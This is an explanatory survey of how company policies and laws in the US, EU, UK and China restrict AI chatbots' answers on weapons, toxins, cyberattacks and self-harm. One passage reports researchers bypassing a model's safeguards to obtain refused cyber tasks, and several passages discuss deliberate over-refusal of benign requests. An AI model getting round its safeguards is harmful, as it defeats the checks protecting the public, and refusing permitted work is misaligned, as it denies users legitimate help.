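# Mandatory and voluntary restrictions on what AI models tell users about dangerous topics

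## Dangerous knowledge and the ways an AI model's answers can be restricted

An output restriction is any measure meant to stop an AI model from giving certain answers. The companies that run the large commercial chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), restrict answers to questions about weapons, poisons, attacks and self-harm. They mostly choose these restrictions themselves. Legislators, prosecutors and researchers now disagree about how far the restrictions should instead be set by law.

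The dispute concerns dangerous knowledge, meaning information that could materially help someone cause serious harm. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, counts advice on building weapons, committing crimes such as cyberattacks, and self-harm as harmful content. These subjects usually appear together in company rules, but they differ considerably in how many people they threaten, how easy the information is to find elsewhere, and how many people need it for legitimate purposes.

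### The subjects

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons could do the most harm. A single successful attack could kill thousands of people, and a contagious pathogen could kill far more. Biology is also the field where legitimate and dangerous work overlap most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Much of the science is public. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, biosecurity experts reported in April 2026 that chatbots had given them alarming answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

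Explosives and attack planning threaten fewer people at a time, and the knowledge involved is more ordinary. Miners, demolition crews and firework makers need to know the chemistry of explosives. An attack plan may consist entirely of everyday facts, so a list of forbidden facts would miss it. On December 3, 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a US coalition, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies asking for wider safeguards against the planning of gun violence. The letters followed a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas linked to AI chats, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

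An AI model can carry out a cyberattack as well as describe one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places the company's GPT-6 Astra model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability, which means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can discover new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended software and turn them into working attacks, with no need for step-by-step human direction. Defenders need the same skill to find flaws before criminals do. Cyberattacks mostly cause financial losses, compromised data and interrupted services, but an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people.

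Self-harm differs from other dangerous topics because the person at risk is usually the user. The information is easy to find, and those who ask for it include nurses, worried relatives, novelists and people in crisis, whom a bare refusal may harm. GAO counts a system's failure to discourage a user's interest in self-harm as a harm, so refusing to answer is not automatically safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing the model on conversations in which the danger is apparent from the whole exchange but not from any single message. OpenAI also trains the model to apply separate, age-specific boundaries for users believed to be under 18.

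### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classified these hazards partly by what one person conveys to another. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint or the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough to guide a well-prepared person even without specifics. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that is already public. Bostrom reasoned that this helps adversaries by narrowing their search among countless ways of doing harm.

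The attention hazard weakens the companies' reply that their models only repeat public information, because a chatbot that picks the few relevant facts out of a library has done some of the searching. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) emphasize explanation instead. They concede that the facts exist elsewhere, but argue that using them used to take years of training and that a model can now explain them step by step to almost anyone. Both arguments describe how an AI answer could add danger, but neither estimates how much. Researchers call this amount uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with other sources alone.

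Bostrom wrote in his paper that the best response to an information hazard is often no response, because the benefits of information so far outweigh its harms. Clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary may infer from the attempt that the secret is valuable. Policies of secrecy have also often served special interests. Bostrom left the policy question open, and either side of the present debate can use his categories.

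### One question on its way through a chatbot

A student might ask a commercial chatbot how a certain toxin acts on the body. Any pharmacology course could cover the question, but someone planning a poisoning might also ask it. Several safeguards stand between the question and the answer, partly because no single one is reliable. GAO reports that the US standards agency and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured.

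The first restriction comes from the model's own training. Older models learned to comply or refuse according to how harmful a request looked, which works for plainly malicious requests but not for dual-use questions, where the same information can serve good or bad ends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used instead for GPT-5. During training, a scoring system penalises answers that break company policy, with heavier penalties for worse breaches. It rewards safe answers according to how helpful they are, and can also reward an explained refusal that offers a safe alternative. Yuan and colleagues reason that a general answer to a biology question can be safe where a detailed, actionable one would help someone cause harm. So the student would probably learn which organs the toxin affects, what symptoms follow and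 how doctors treat them, but would learn nothing about making or delivering it. OpenAI found that when a model trained this way did give unsafe answers, they were less severe than those from a model with the older training.

OpenAI writes the policies behind those rewards and can change them for the next model. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more broadly with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so two people could ask the same question about a toxin and get different answers.

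The next restriction is the classifier, a separate program that reads questions or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with classifiers that blocked almost all biology and passed the blocked questions to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced narrower classifiers that cut these handovers by about 85% in its own tests. Fable 5 now answers most questions from people learning biology, while questions about toxicology, virology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. The student's question fits partly into both groups, and its wording may well decide which model answers it.

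Refusing a legitimate question because it resembles a dangerous one is usually called over-refusal, and some of it is deliberate. Anthropic has explained that it sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, because a wide margin catches more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic also writes the classifier's rules, which it calls a constitution. For the August change, it asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses, and retrained the classifier on the new rules.

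Companies also review accounts after the fact. A single textbook question would hardly draw notice, but weeks of questions about producing the toxin might, especially from someone hiding their location. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to analyse. Reviewers face a harder problem in biology, because researchers may not know what their research is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

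An AI company bans users under its own usage policy and mostly decides for itself whether to tell anyone else. US law does not generally require companies to report questions about biological weapons and poisons to the authorities, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI banned accounts whose users had sought such information but did not notify the police in those cases. It says it does report imminent and credible risks.

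Trusted access, by contrast, loosens restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks an organisation to prove its identity and show a research purpose that fits its mission. Approved uses include supervised scientific education, so the student's university could in principle apply. The terms let OpenAI suspend access "in its sole discretion" and change the conditions by posting a notice. Some models are available only on terms of this kind, such as the biology and drug discovery model presented in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

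Anthropic now thinks that frontier biology, the work only the most capable models can do, belongs entirely behind such a gate. It believes nobody can reliably judge a user's intent in highly technical work, so a classifier alone cannot both allow the benefit and prevent the harm. Anthropic developed its access programme for the advanced biology abilities of its Mythos 5.1 model with the US government, so the government has some part in deciding how scientists get these answers.

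### From private policy to government approval

A six-step scale describes restrictions on AI models' answers better than the usual division into voluntary and mandatory. A company chooses to adopt voluntary safeguards and may drop them, while the law requires mandatory restrictions and penalizes violations. A law can also fall between these categories. It can force a company to keep its own promises without dictating what they are, or make the company pay for harm without specifying which answers are forbidden.

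| Step | Who decides what the model withholds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy | The company, in rules it need not show anyone | Nothing outside the company |
| Public promise | The company, in a document it may rewrite | Bad publicity, perhaps a claim that it misled customers |
| Legal duty to publish a policy and follow it | The company; the law requires only that a policy exist and that the company keep to it | A penalty for publishing nothing or for departing from the policy |
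| Duty of care | The company at first; a court or regulator later judges whether it took reasonable steps against foreseeable harm | Damages or a penalty, usually after someone has suffered harm |
| Legally banned answers | The legislature, or a regulator acting for it | A penalty for giving the answer, whether or not harm follows |
| Government approval before release | A public authority, which can demand changes first | No lawful release, and a penalty for releasing anyway |

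Most of the restrictions the student met belong in the top two rows of the table. The classifier's detailed rules are private policy. A safety framework is a published document in which a company says which model abilities call for which safeguards. It is a public promise, and OpenAI's "Critical" rating comes from one. If the law made such a document binding, the student would notice no change, because the company would still write the same rule about toxins. A company with a policy that required little could fully comply with that law.

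A duty of care does not specify in advance what a model may say about the toxin. The company has to guess what a court would consider reasonable, and it may guess cautiously. A ban removes the guesswork, but it has to describe what it bans. This raises Bostrom's attention hazard again, because readers of a statute precise enough to obey could learn which knowledge the state considers most potent.

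Unlike all the other restrictions, approval before release applies to a whole model. If the authority held up a model over weapons knowledge, the student would lose the chemistry lessons too. The US government has already shown that it can remove access to a model after release. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reported in July that Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after temporary restrictions under US export controls.

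The scale is based on who decides, which indicates little about how much a model withholds. Anthropic, a private company, chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, a restriction probably stricter than any a legislature would pass.

### The questions of fact

How much useful research a society should give up for safety is a matter of values, and the companies disagree about it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 pairings of a model with the software that runs it and found that refusal rates varied widely between providers. But people with the same values can still want different steps on the scale because they disagree about four questions of fact.

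Even a perfect restriction on AI answers prevents little harm if those answers help a would-be attacker little more than a library and a search engine would. The experts SFist cites say that a biological attack would still take significant expertise. But Anthropic found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor.

Company safeguards may not last without a legal duty, because a company can loosen its rules a month after tightening them. GAO observes that developers' incentives favour performance over addressing problems such as misuse. But a company also has its own reasons to avoid being the one whose model helped a murderer.

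Separating dangerous answers about toxins from legitimate ones is hard even for a company that can retrain its classifier within weeks. A legislature would have to define the difference in words and would revise that definition far less often.

Open-weight and foreign models could undermine a national rule. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Classifiers, account bans and trusted access all depend on a company controlling access to the model, so a person who runs the model at home can leave them out. Only the restrictions trained into the model come with the files, and the user can change those too.

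## What the law already requires of AI answers

Most AI laws now in force let companies decide what their models will answer. They require a company to have or publish a procedure for managing serious risks, and penalize it if it doesn't. China's rules, the main exception, list kinds of content a chatbot must not produce, and a Chinese national standard sets the share of forbidden questions it should refuse. California has also started to regulate what a chatbot may encourage a child to do.

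### US federal law

No federal statute requires AI companies in general to block dangerous answers, and companies mostly have no duty to report the people who ask for them. However, Section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to teach someone to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction while intending the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime, or knowing that the learner plans one. A company whose chatbot answers a stranger usually has neither the intent nor the knowledge. The case is less clear if the user has typed out a plan for murder, because a court would have to decide whether a company knows about a message that only its software has processed.

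On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed federal agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It also gave agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order contains no rule about what AI models tell users, and it does not mention biology, explosives or self-harm. Its section on crime directs prosecutors toward people who use AI to break into computers.

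Another clause disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for releasing a model. Just Security argued that the administration could not have created such a requirement through the order anyway, because the order invoked no statute that would allow it and courts would have blocked the attempt.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different legal route to force two models off the market. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), recounts that at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from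 everyone that evening. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a military reason in the letter. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. But the dispute that led to the letter was about an output restriction. Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to perform cyber tasks it was supposed to refuse.

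David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the test had found a few minor software vulnerabilities that the government already knew about, and that other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders cannot check Sacks's account. If Anthropic was right, the order kept very little dangerous knowledge from users, since they could have asked a competitor's model the same thing.

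Commerce had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It relied on an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, without public notice or consultation, that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet restricted foreign nationals from all countries and did not explain which military use the models would serve.

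It is also doubtful whether a company exports anything by letting a foreigner use its model. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone using Fable sees only the model's replies, never its files or code. Commerce has held that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department could respond that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its replies to an enormous number of questions. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing, because a programmer can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the rule on foreigners inside the United States exempts that version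 anyway.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that an answer itself could be controlled "technology". The regulations define that term to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for conducting cyberattacks. A company might therefore need a licence to send an answer containing such information to a foreign user. Under this theory, export law already restricts particular answers from any US chatbot with foreign users. The theory doesn't fit the June letter well, because Lutnick named two whole models and no particular outputs. The regulations also exempt published information, so an answer that merely repeats a textbook would probably not be controlled.

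Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, eighteen days after the letter, but Mythos 5 came back only for approved US organisations. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic thus has to report dangerous users to the government under a private agreement rather than a statute. S&P Global (2026) reported that the June action went through no interagency review, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that it did not need one.

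### De facto licensing

On June 26, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. It limited the release at the government's request, without any export-control letter. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, treats the two episodes together as a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finalised its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner's October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026), includes among those questions which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

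The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank and persistent critic of President Trump, bases its case partly on the inference that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI spoke only of a request, but the inference is reasonable because the two events were two weeks apart. Strictly speaking, though, licensing requires a law that forbids releasing a model without approval, and the United States has no such law. A company that ignored a request would risk an export-control letter of doubtful legality, which could still keep its model offline for weeks before a court ruled on it. That risk may be enough to deter a company planning a launch from ignoring the request.

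Outsiders cannot tell whether the government uses this influence to change what models answer. Its only published criterion for review, in the June order, concerns cyber ability, so a model that explained pathogens too freely might not trigger the review.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's main law on frontier models, governs procedures and disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how they apply safeguards if it could. The statute sets no minimum for those safeguards. A company that switched off a classifier promised in its framework would break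 the law, but it would probably comply if it revised the framework and published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

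The definition of catastrophic risk excludes many dangerous answers. It covers only risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon counts. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so teaching a criminal to hack does not. Advice on self-harm, or on a bomb that might kill ten people, is also excluded.

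The statute also excludes information that anyone could find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This gives companies a legal version of their usual defence, that their models only repeat public information. The wording doesn't settle the point about explanation that Rauba and colleagues raised. A court might well find that a lesson assembled from twenty scattered papers is not in a similar form, even though everything in it appears in those papers.

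Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most incidents on the statutory list involve harm that has already happened, so an answer that helps a user with a pathogen does not clearly count as an incident if the user has not yet hurt anyone.

A company that publishes nothing, makes false statements or doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The state's attorney general enforces the law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For the smallest company subject to these duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of yearly revenue.

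California's companion chatbot law, *SB243*, comes closer to regulating the answer. In force since January 2026, it covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs. An operator may not offer one without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish details of that protocol. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Because the law requires a procedure, a single bad answer would not necessarily prove a violation. But people can also sue operators for at least $1,000 in damages, plus legal fees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

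Governor Newsom approved a stricter law for children on September 10, 2026. Its main duties begin on July 1, 2027. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm, use narcotics or alcohol, engage in disordered eating or physically harm others. The chatbot also must not try to diagnose or treat a child's illness unless it is a regulated medical device. Operators must assess risks to children before release and submit to independent audits. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Prosecutors and children who suffer actual harm can sue.

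The list in SB 1119 mostly concerns encouragement, so a factual answer to a teenager's question about overdoses would not automatically breach it. The statute expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. The statute may affect adults too, because an operator that does not determine its users' ages must apply the protections for children to everyone. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern outside assessors of AI systems and set no rules for what those systems answer.

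New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, closely follows SB 53. From January 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the state legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such ban and, like SB 53, governs procedures and disclosure.

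All these state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state AI rules and gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to list the "onerous" ones. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, identifies the most comprehensive laws of California and Colorado as likely targets. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies have to comply unless Congress or a court blocks the law.

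### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes stronger duties than California does, but they too are mainly about procedure. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act doesn't list questions about weapons that a model must refuse.

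In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can use to show they meet these duties. A company that signs its safety chapter must always examine CBRN risk, along with cyberattacks, loss of control over the model and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, and adds safeguards until the risk is low enough. If safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough, it has to hold the model back. The code's examples of safeguards include training the model to refuse and filtering questions and answers. Signing is optional, but a company that declines, as Meta did, still has to satisfy the Commission that it complies with the Act by other means.

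The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act thus gives it roughly the power that Commerce drew from export law in June. Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

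One part of the Act, Article 5, does apply to outputs. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This could cover a chatbot that pushed a vulnerable teenager toward self-harm, but almost certainly not one that accurately answered an adult's question about toxins.

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, covers chatbots unevenly because Parliament wrote it for social media and search engines. The regulator, Ofcom, explained in November 2024 that the Act applies to chatbots that search several websites, and to services where users share chatbots or their output with each other. These services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including content that encourages or assists suicide, or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. These duties largely don't apply to a chatbot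 that answers one person privately from its training alone. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

### China's refusal tests

China's Interim Measures of 2023 forbid public AI services to generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, promotes terrorism or otherwise breaks the law. A provider that discovers a user engaged in illegal activity must warn, restrict or cut off that user and report the matter to the authorities. Services able to influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the regulators. The authorities can warn a provider that breaks the rules or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases they can suspend its service.

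Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the Interim Measures govern services directly and that technical documents support them with more specific requirements. A cybersecurity standards committee issued one such document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in February 2024. It formed the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025, and is published in English translation as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but a company has good reason to meet it because it supports the filing process that a public chatbot has to go through.

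For the standard's refusal test, a company writes at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. An assessor then picks at least 300 from each set. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and at most 5% of the permitted ones. With samples of exactly 300, a model could answer 15 forbidden questions, refuse 15 permitted ones and still pass.

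A second test uses at least 1,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers must contain none of those risks. This minimum is in the main text of the standard, while the two refusal percentages are in an appendix marked "for reference".

None of the American or European rules described above limits over-refusal, but the main text of the Chinese standard does. It requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously seek illegal or "unhealthy" content, and to answer all others. The Standardization Administration of China also bars companies from taking training data from a source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, so some knowledge should never enter the model. Companies must also screen what users type and tell them that repeated illegal input will lead to measures such as suspension.

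The forbidden list includes political speech. Its first group, violations of "socialist core values", includes inciting subversion, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as promoting terrorism, violence and pornography. Another group covers nine kinds of discrimination. The two groups contain 17 risks, and the 500 forbidden questions must include at least 20 on each risk.

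None of the 31 risks mentions weapons, poisons or hacking by name. A question about producing a toxin might count as promoting terrorism, or come under the catch-all for other content prohibited by law. One of the 31 is endangering another person's physical or mental health, but the refusal questions do not have to cover it. A model could therefore pass the refusal test without being asked about making a weapon.

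The permitted questions have a similar gap. They must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health, but they need not include chemistry, biology or computer security. So the 5% limit does little to protect a toxicology student, and a passing score is weak evidence that a model can tell dangerous science from ordinary science.

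Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because competition in China's AI industry is fierce and models are replaced quickly. The organisations that helped draft the standard included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, which are themselves subject to its test.

### One dangerous question under four sets of rules

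If an adult asks a large company's chatbot how to make a deadly toxin in quantity and the chatbot explains how, the legal consequences depend on which rules apply.

| Rules | Did the law forbid the answer? | What the company has to do | Possible consequences for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Generally no, unless the company intended or knew of a violent crime; export law might cover an answer to a foreign user | Nothing in general, though Anthropic has agreed to report malicious activity | No general penalty for the answer, but Commerce may try to restrict the whole model |
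| California | No | Follow its own published framework, and report the incident if catastrophic harm results | Up to $1 million per violation if it departed from the framework |
| European Union | No specific ban | Assess and reduce CBRN risk, which in practice may mean training the model to refuse, and report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possibly an order to withdraw the model |
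| China | Probably, under general bans on illegal content, though no listed risk names toxins | Stop the illegal output, act against a user engaged in illegal activity and report to the authorities | A warning or an order to correct the problem, and in serious cases suspension of the service |

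## The case for leaving restrictions to companies

Defenders of voluntary safeguards want the law to keep letting companies decide what their AI models tell users. When six AI companies promised new safety controls in September 2026, President Trump, the most powerful of these defenders, told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Defenders seldom object to the restrictions themselves. They think companies know more about misuse than legislators do, can act on it faster, and have enough to lose from a disaster to be careful without a legal requirement.

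### What the companies promise

A company's usage policy prohibits certain uses of its models, such as developing weapons, and the company can ban customers who violate it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

The frameworks deal only with the most serious harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Companies therefore handle bomb-making, shootings and self-harm mainly through usage policies and ordinary model training.

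| Company and version | What triggers stricter safeguards | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, trusted access, and constant testing for ways around the safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model that could give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, or automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
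| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model that reaches a "critical capability level", for example in CBRN weapons or cyberattacks | Release only after an internal review finds the safety case adequate |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack | No release until safeguards bring the risk down to a moderate level |
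| xAI, June 2026 | A prompt that shows intent to develop, use or spread weapons of mass destruction | Training to refuse, standing instructions to the model, and classifiers on CBRN topics |

Four of the companies look at what the model can do, while xAI (2026), which belongs to SpaceX, looks at what the user reveals. A poisoner posing as a toxicology student reveals no intent to harm, so xAI relies heavily on its classifiers, which check questions on CBRN topics. xAI also tests its models before release and promises to release them only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

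OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it can't avoid the stricter safeguards by arguing that a competitor's chatbot would give the same answer. But if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it announces the change, judges that overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and stays more protective than the rival.

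Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls voluntary, also has a higher threshold. It applies to models that could replace the few hundred leading specialists who might help a well-funded team create a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19. For these models, Anthropic promises equally strong protections over a wider range of uses. None of the policy's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. Anthropic also says it cannot guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting.

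All five companies can rewrite these documents without outside permission. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who oversee the company's public mission. At OpenAI, senior leaders can reject the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group, although a board committee oversees their decisions. California's law requires large developers to publish and justify important changes, but it doesn't prevent them.

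Companies are free to revise their policies and do so often. Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026. Under the May 2025 version, the company could release a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company now says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

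xAI has changed its wording in both directions. In August 2025, xAI (2025) applied heightened safeguards to prompts posing a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of large-scale violence. The June 2026 version asks for prompts that demonstrate intent, which is probably narrower, since a question can be risky without revealing a purpose. But xAI's basic refusal rule used to cover clear intent to commit crimes that risk severe harm, and it now covers clear intent to engage in "criminal or dual-use activity". Taken literally, that would include much of toxicology. xAI presumably doesn't apply it literally, and so the text is a poor guide to what its model, Grok, will answer.

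### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, signed a short agreement with President Trump on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

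Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure the models don't break into computer systems. It also agreed to have an internal team check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them, and an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

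The Accord doesn't identify any answer that a model must withhold, and its examples don't include explosives or self-harm. A company could satisfy it with strict or loose safeguards, as long as they work as the company intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, which may eventually narrow that choice.

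CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the White House announced the first deadlines on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting the controls in place. The companies have committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

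A company that misses these dates faces no legal penalty, though Trump called the Accord "morally binding". The Accord is a public promise to Trump, which puts it between private policy and government approval. His Commerce Department had recently forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, so a signatory that broke the promise might reasonably worry about more than bad publicity.

President Biden had already obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023. The fact sheet reproduced in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented them as a step toward an executive order and bipartisan legislation, but Congress has still not passed a general law on dangerous answers from AI models. The signatories of the 2026 Accord say only that it may make sense "over time" to turn their commitments into law, according to the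 law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Speed and expertise

The companies' best argument is that they see misuse first. Anthropic could study 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity because it had the records. A regulator would have to request those records, and a legislator would probably learn of any pattern in them a year later.

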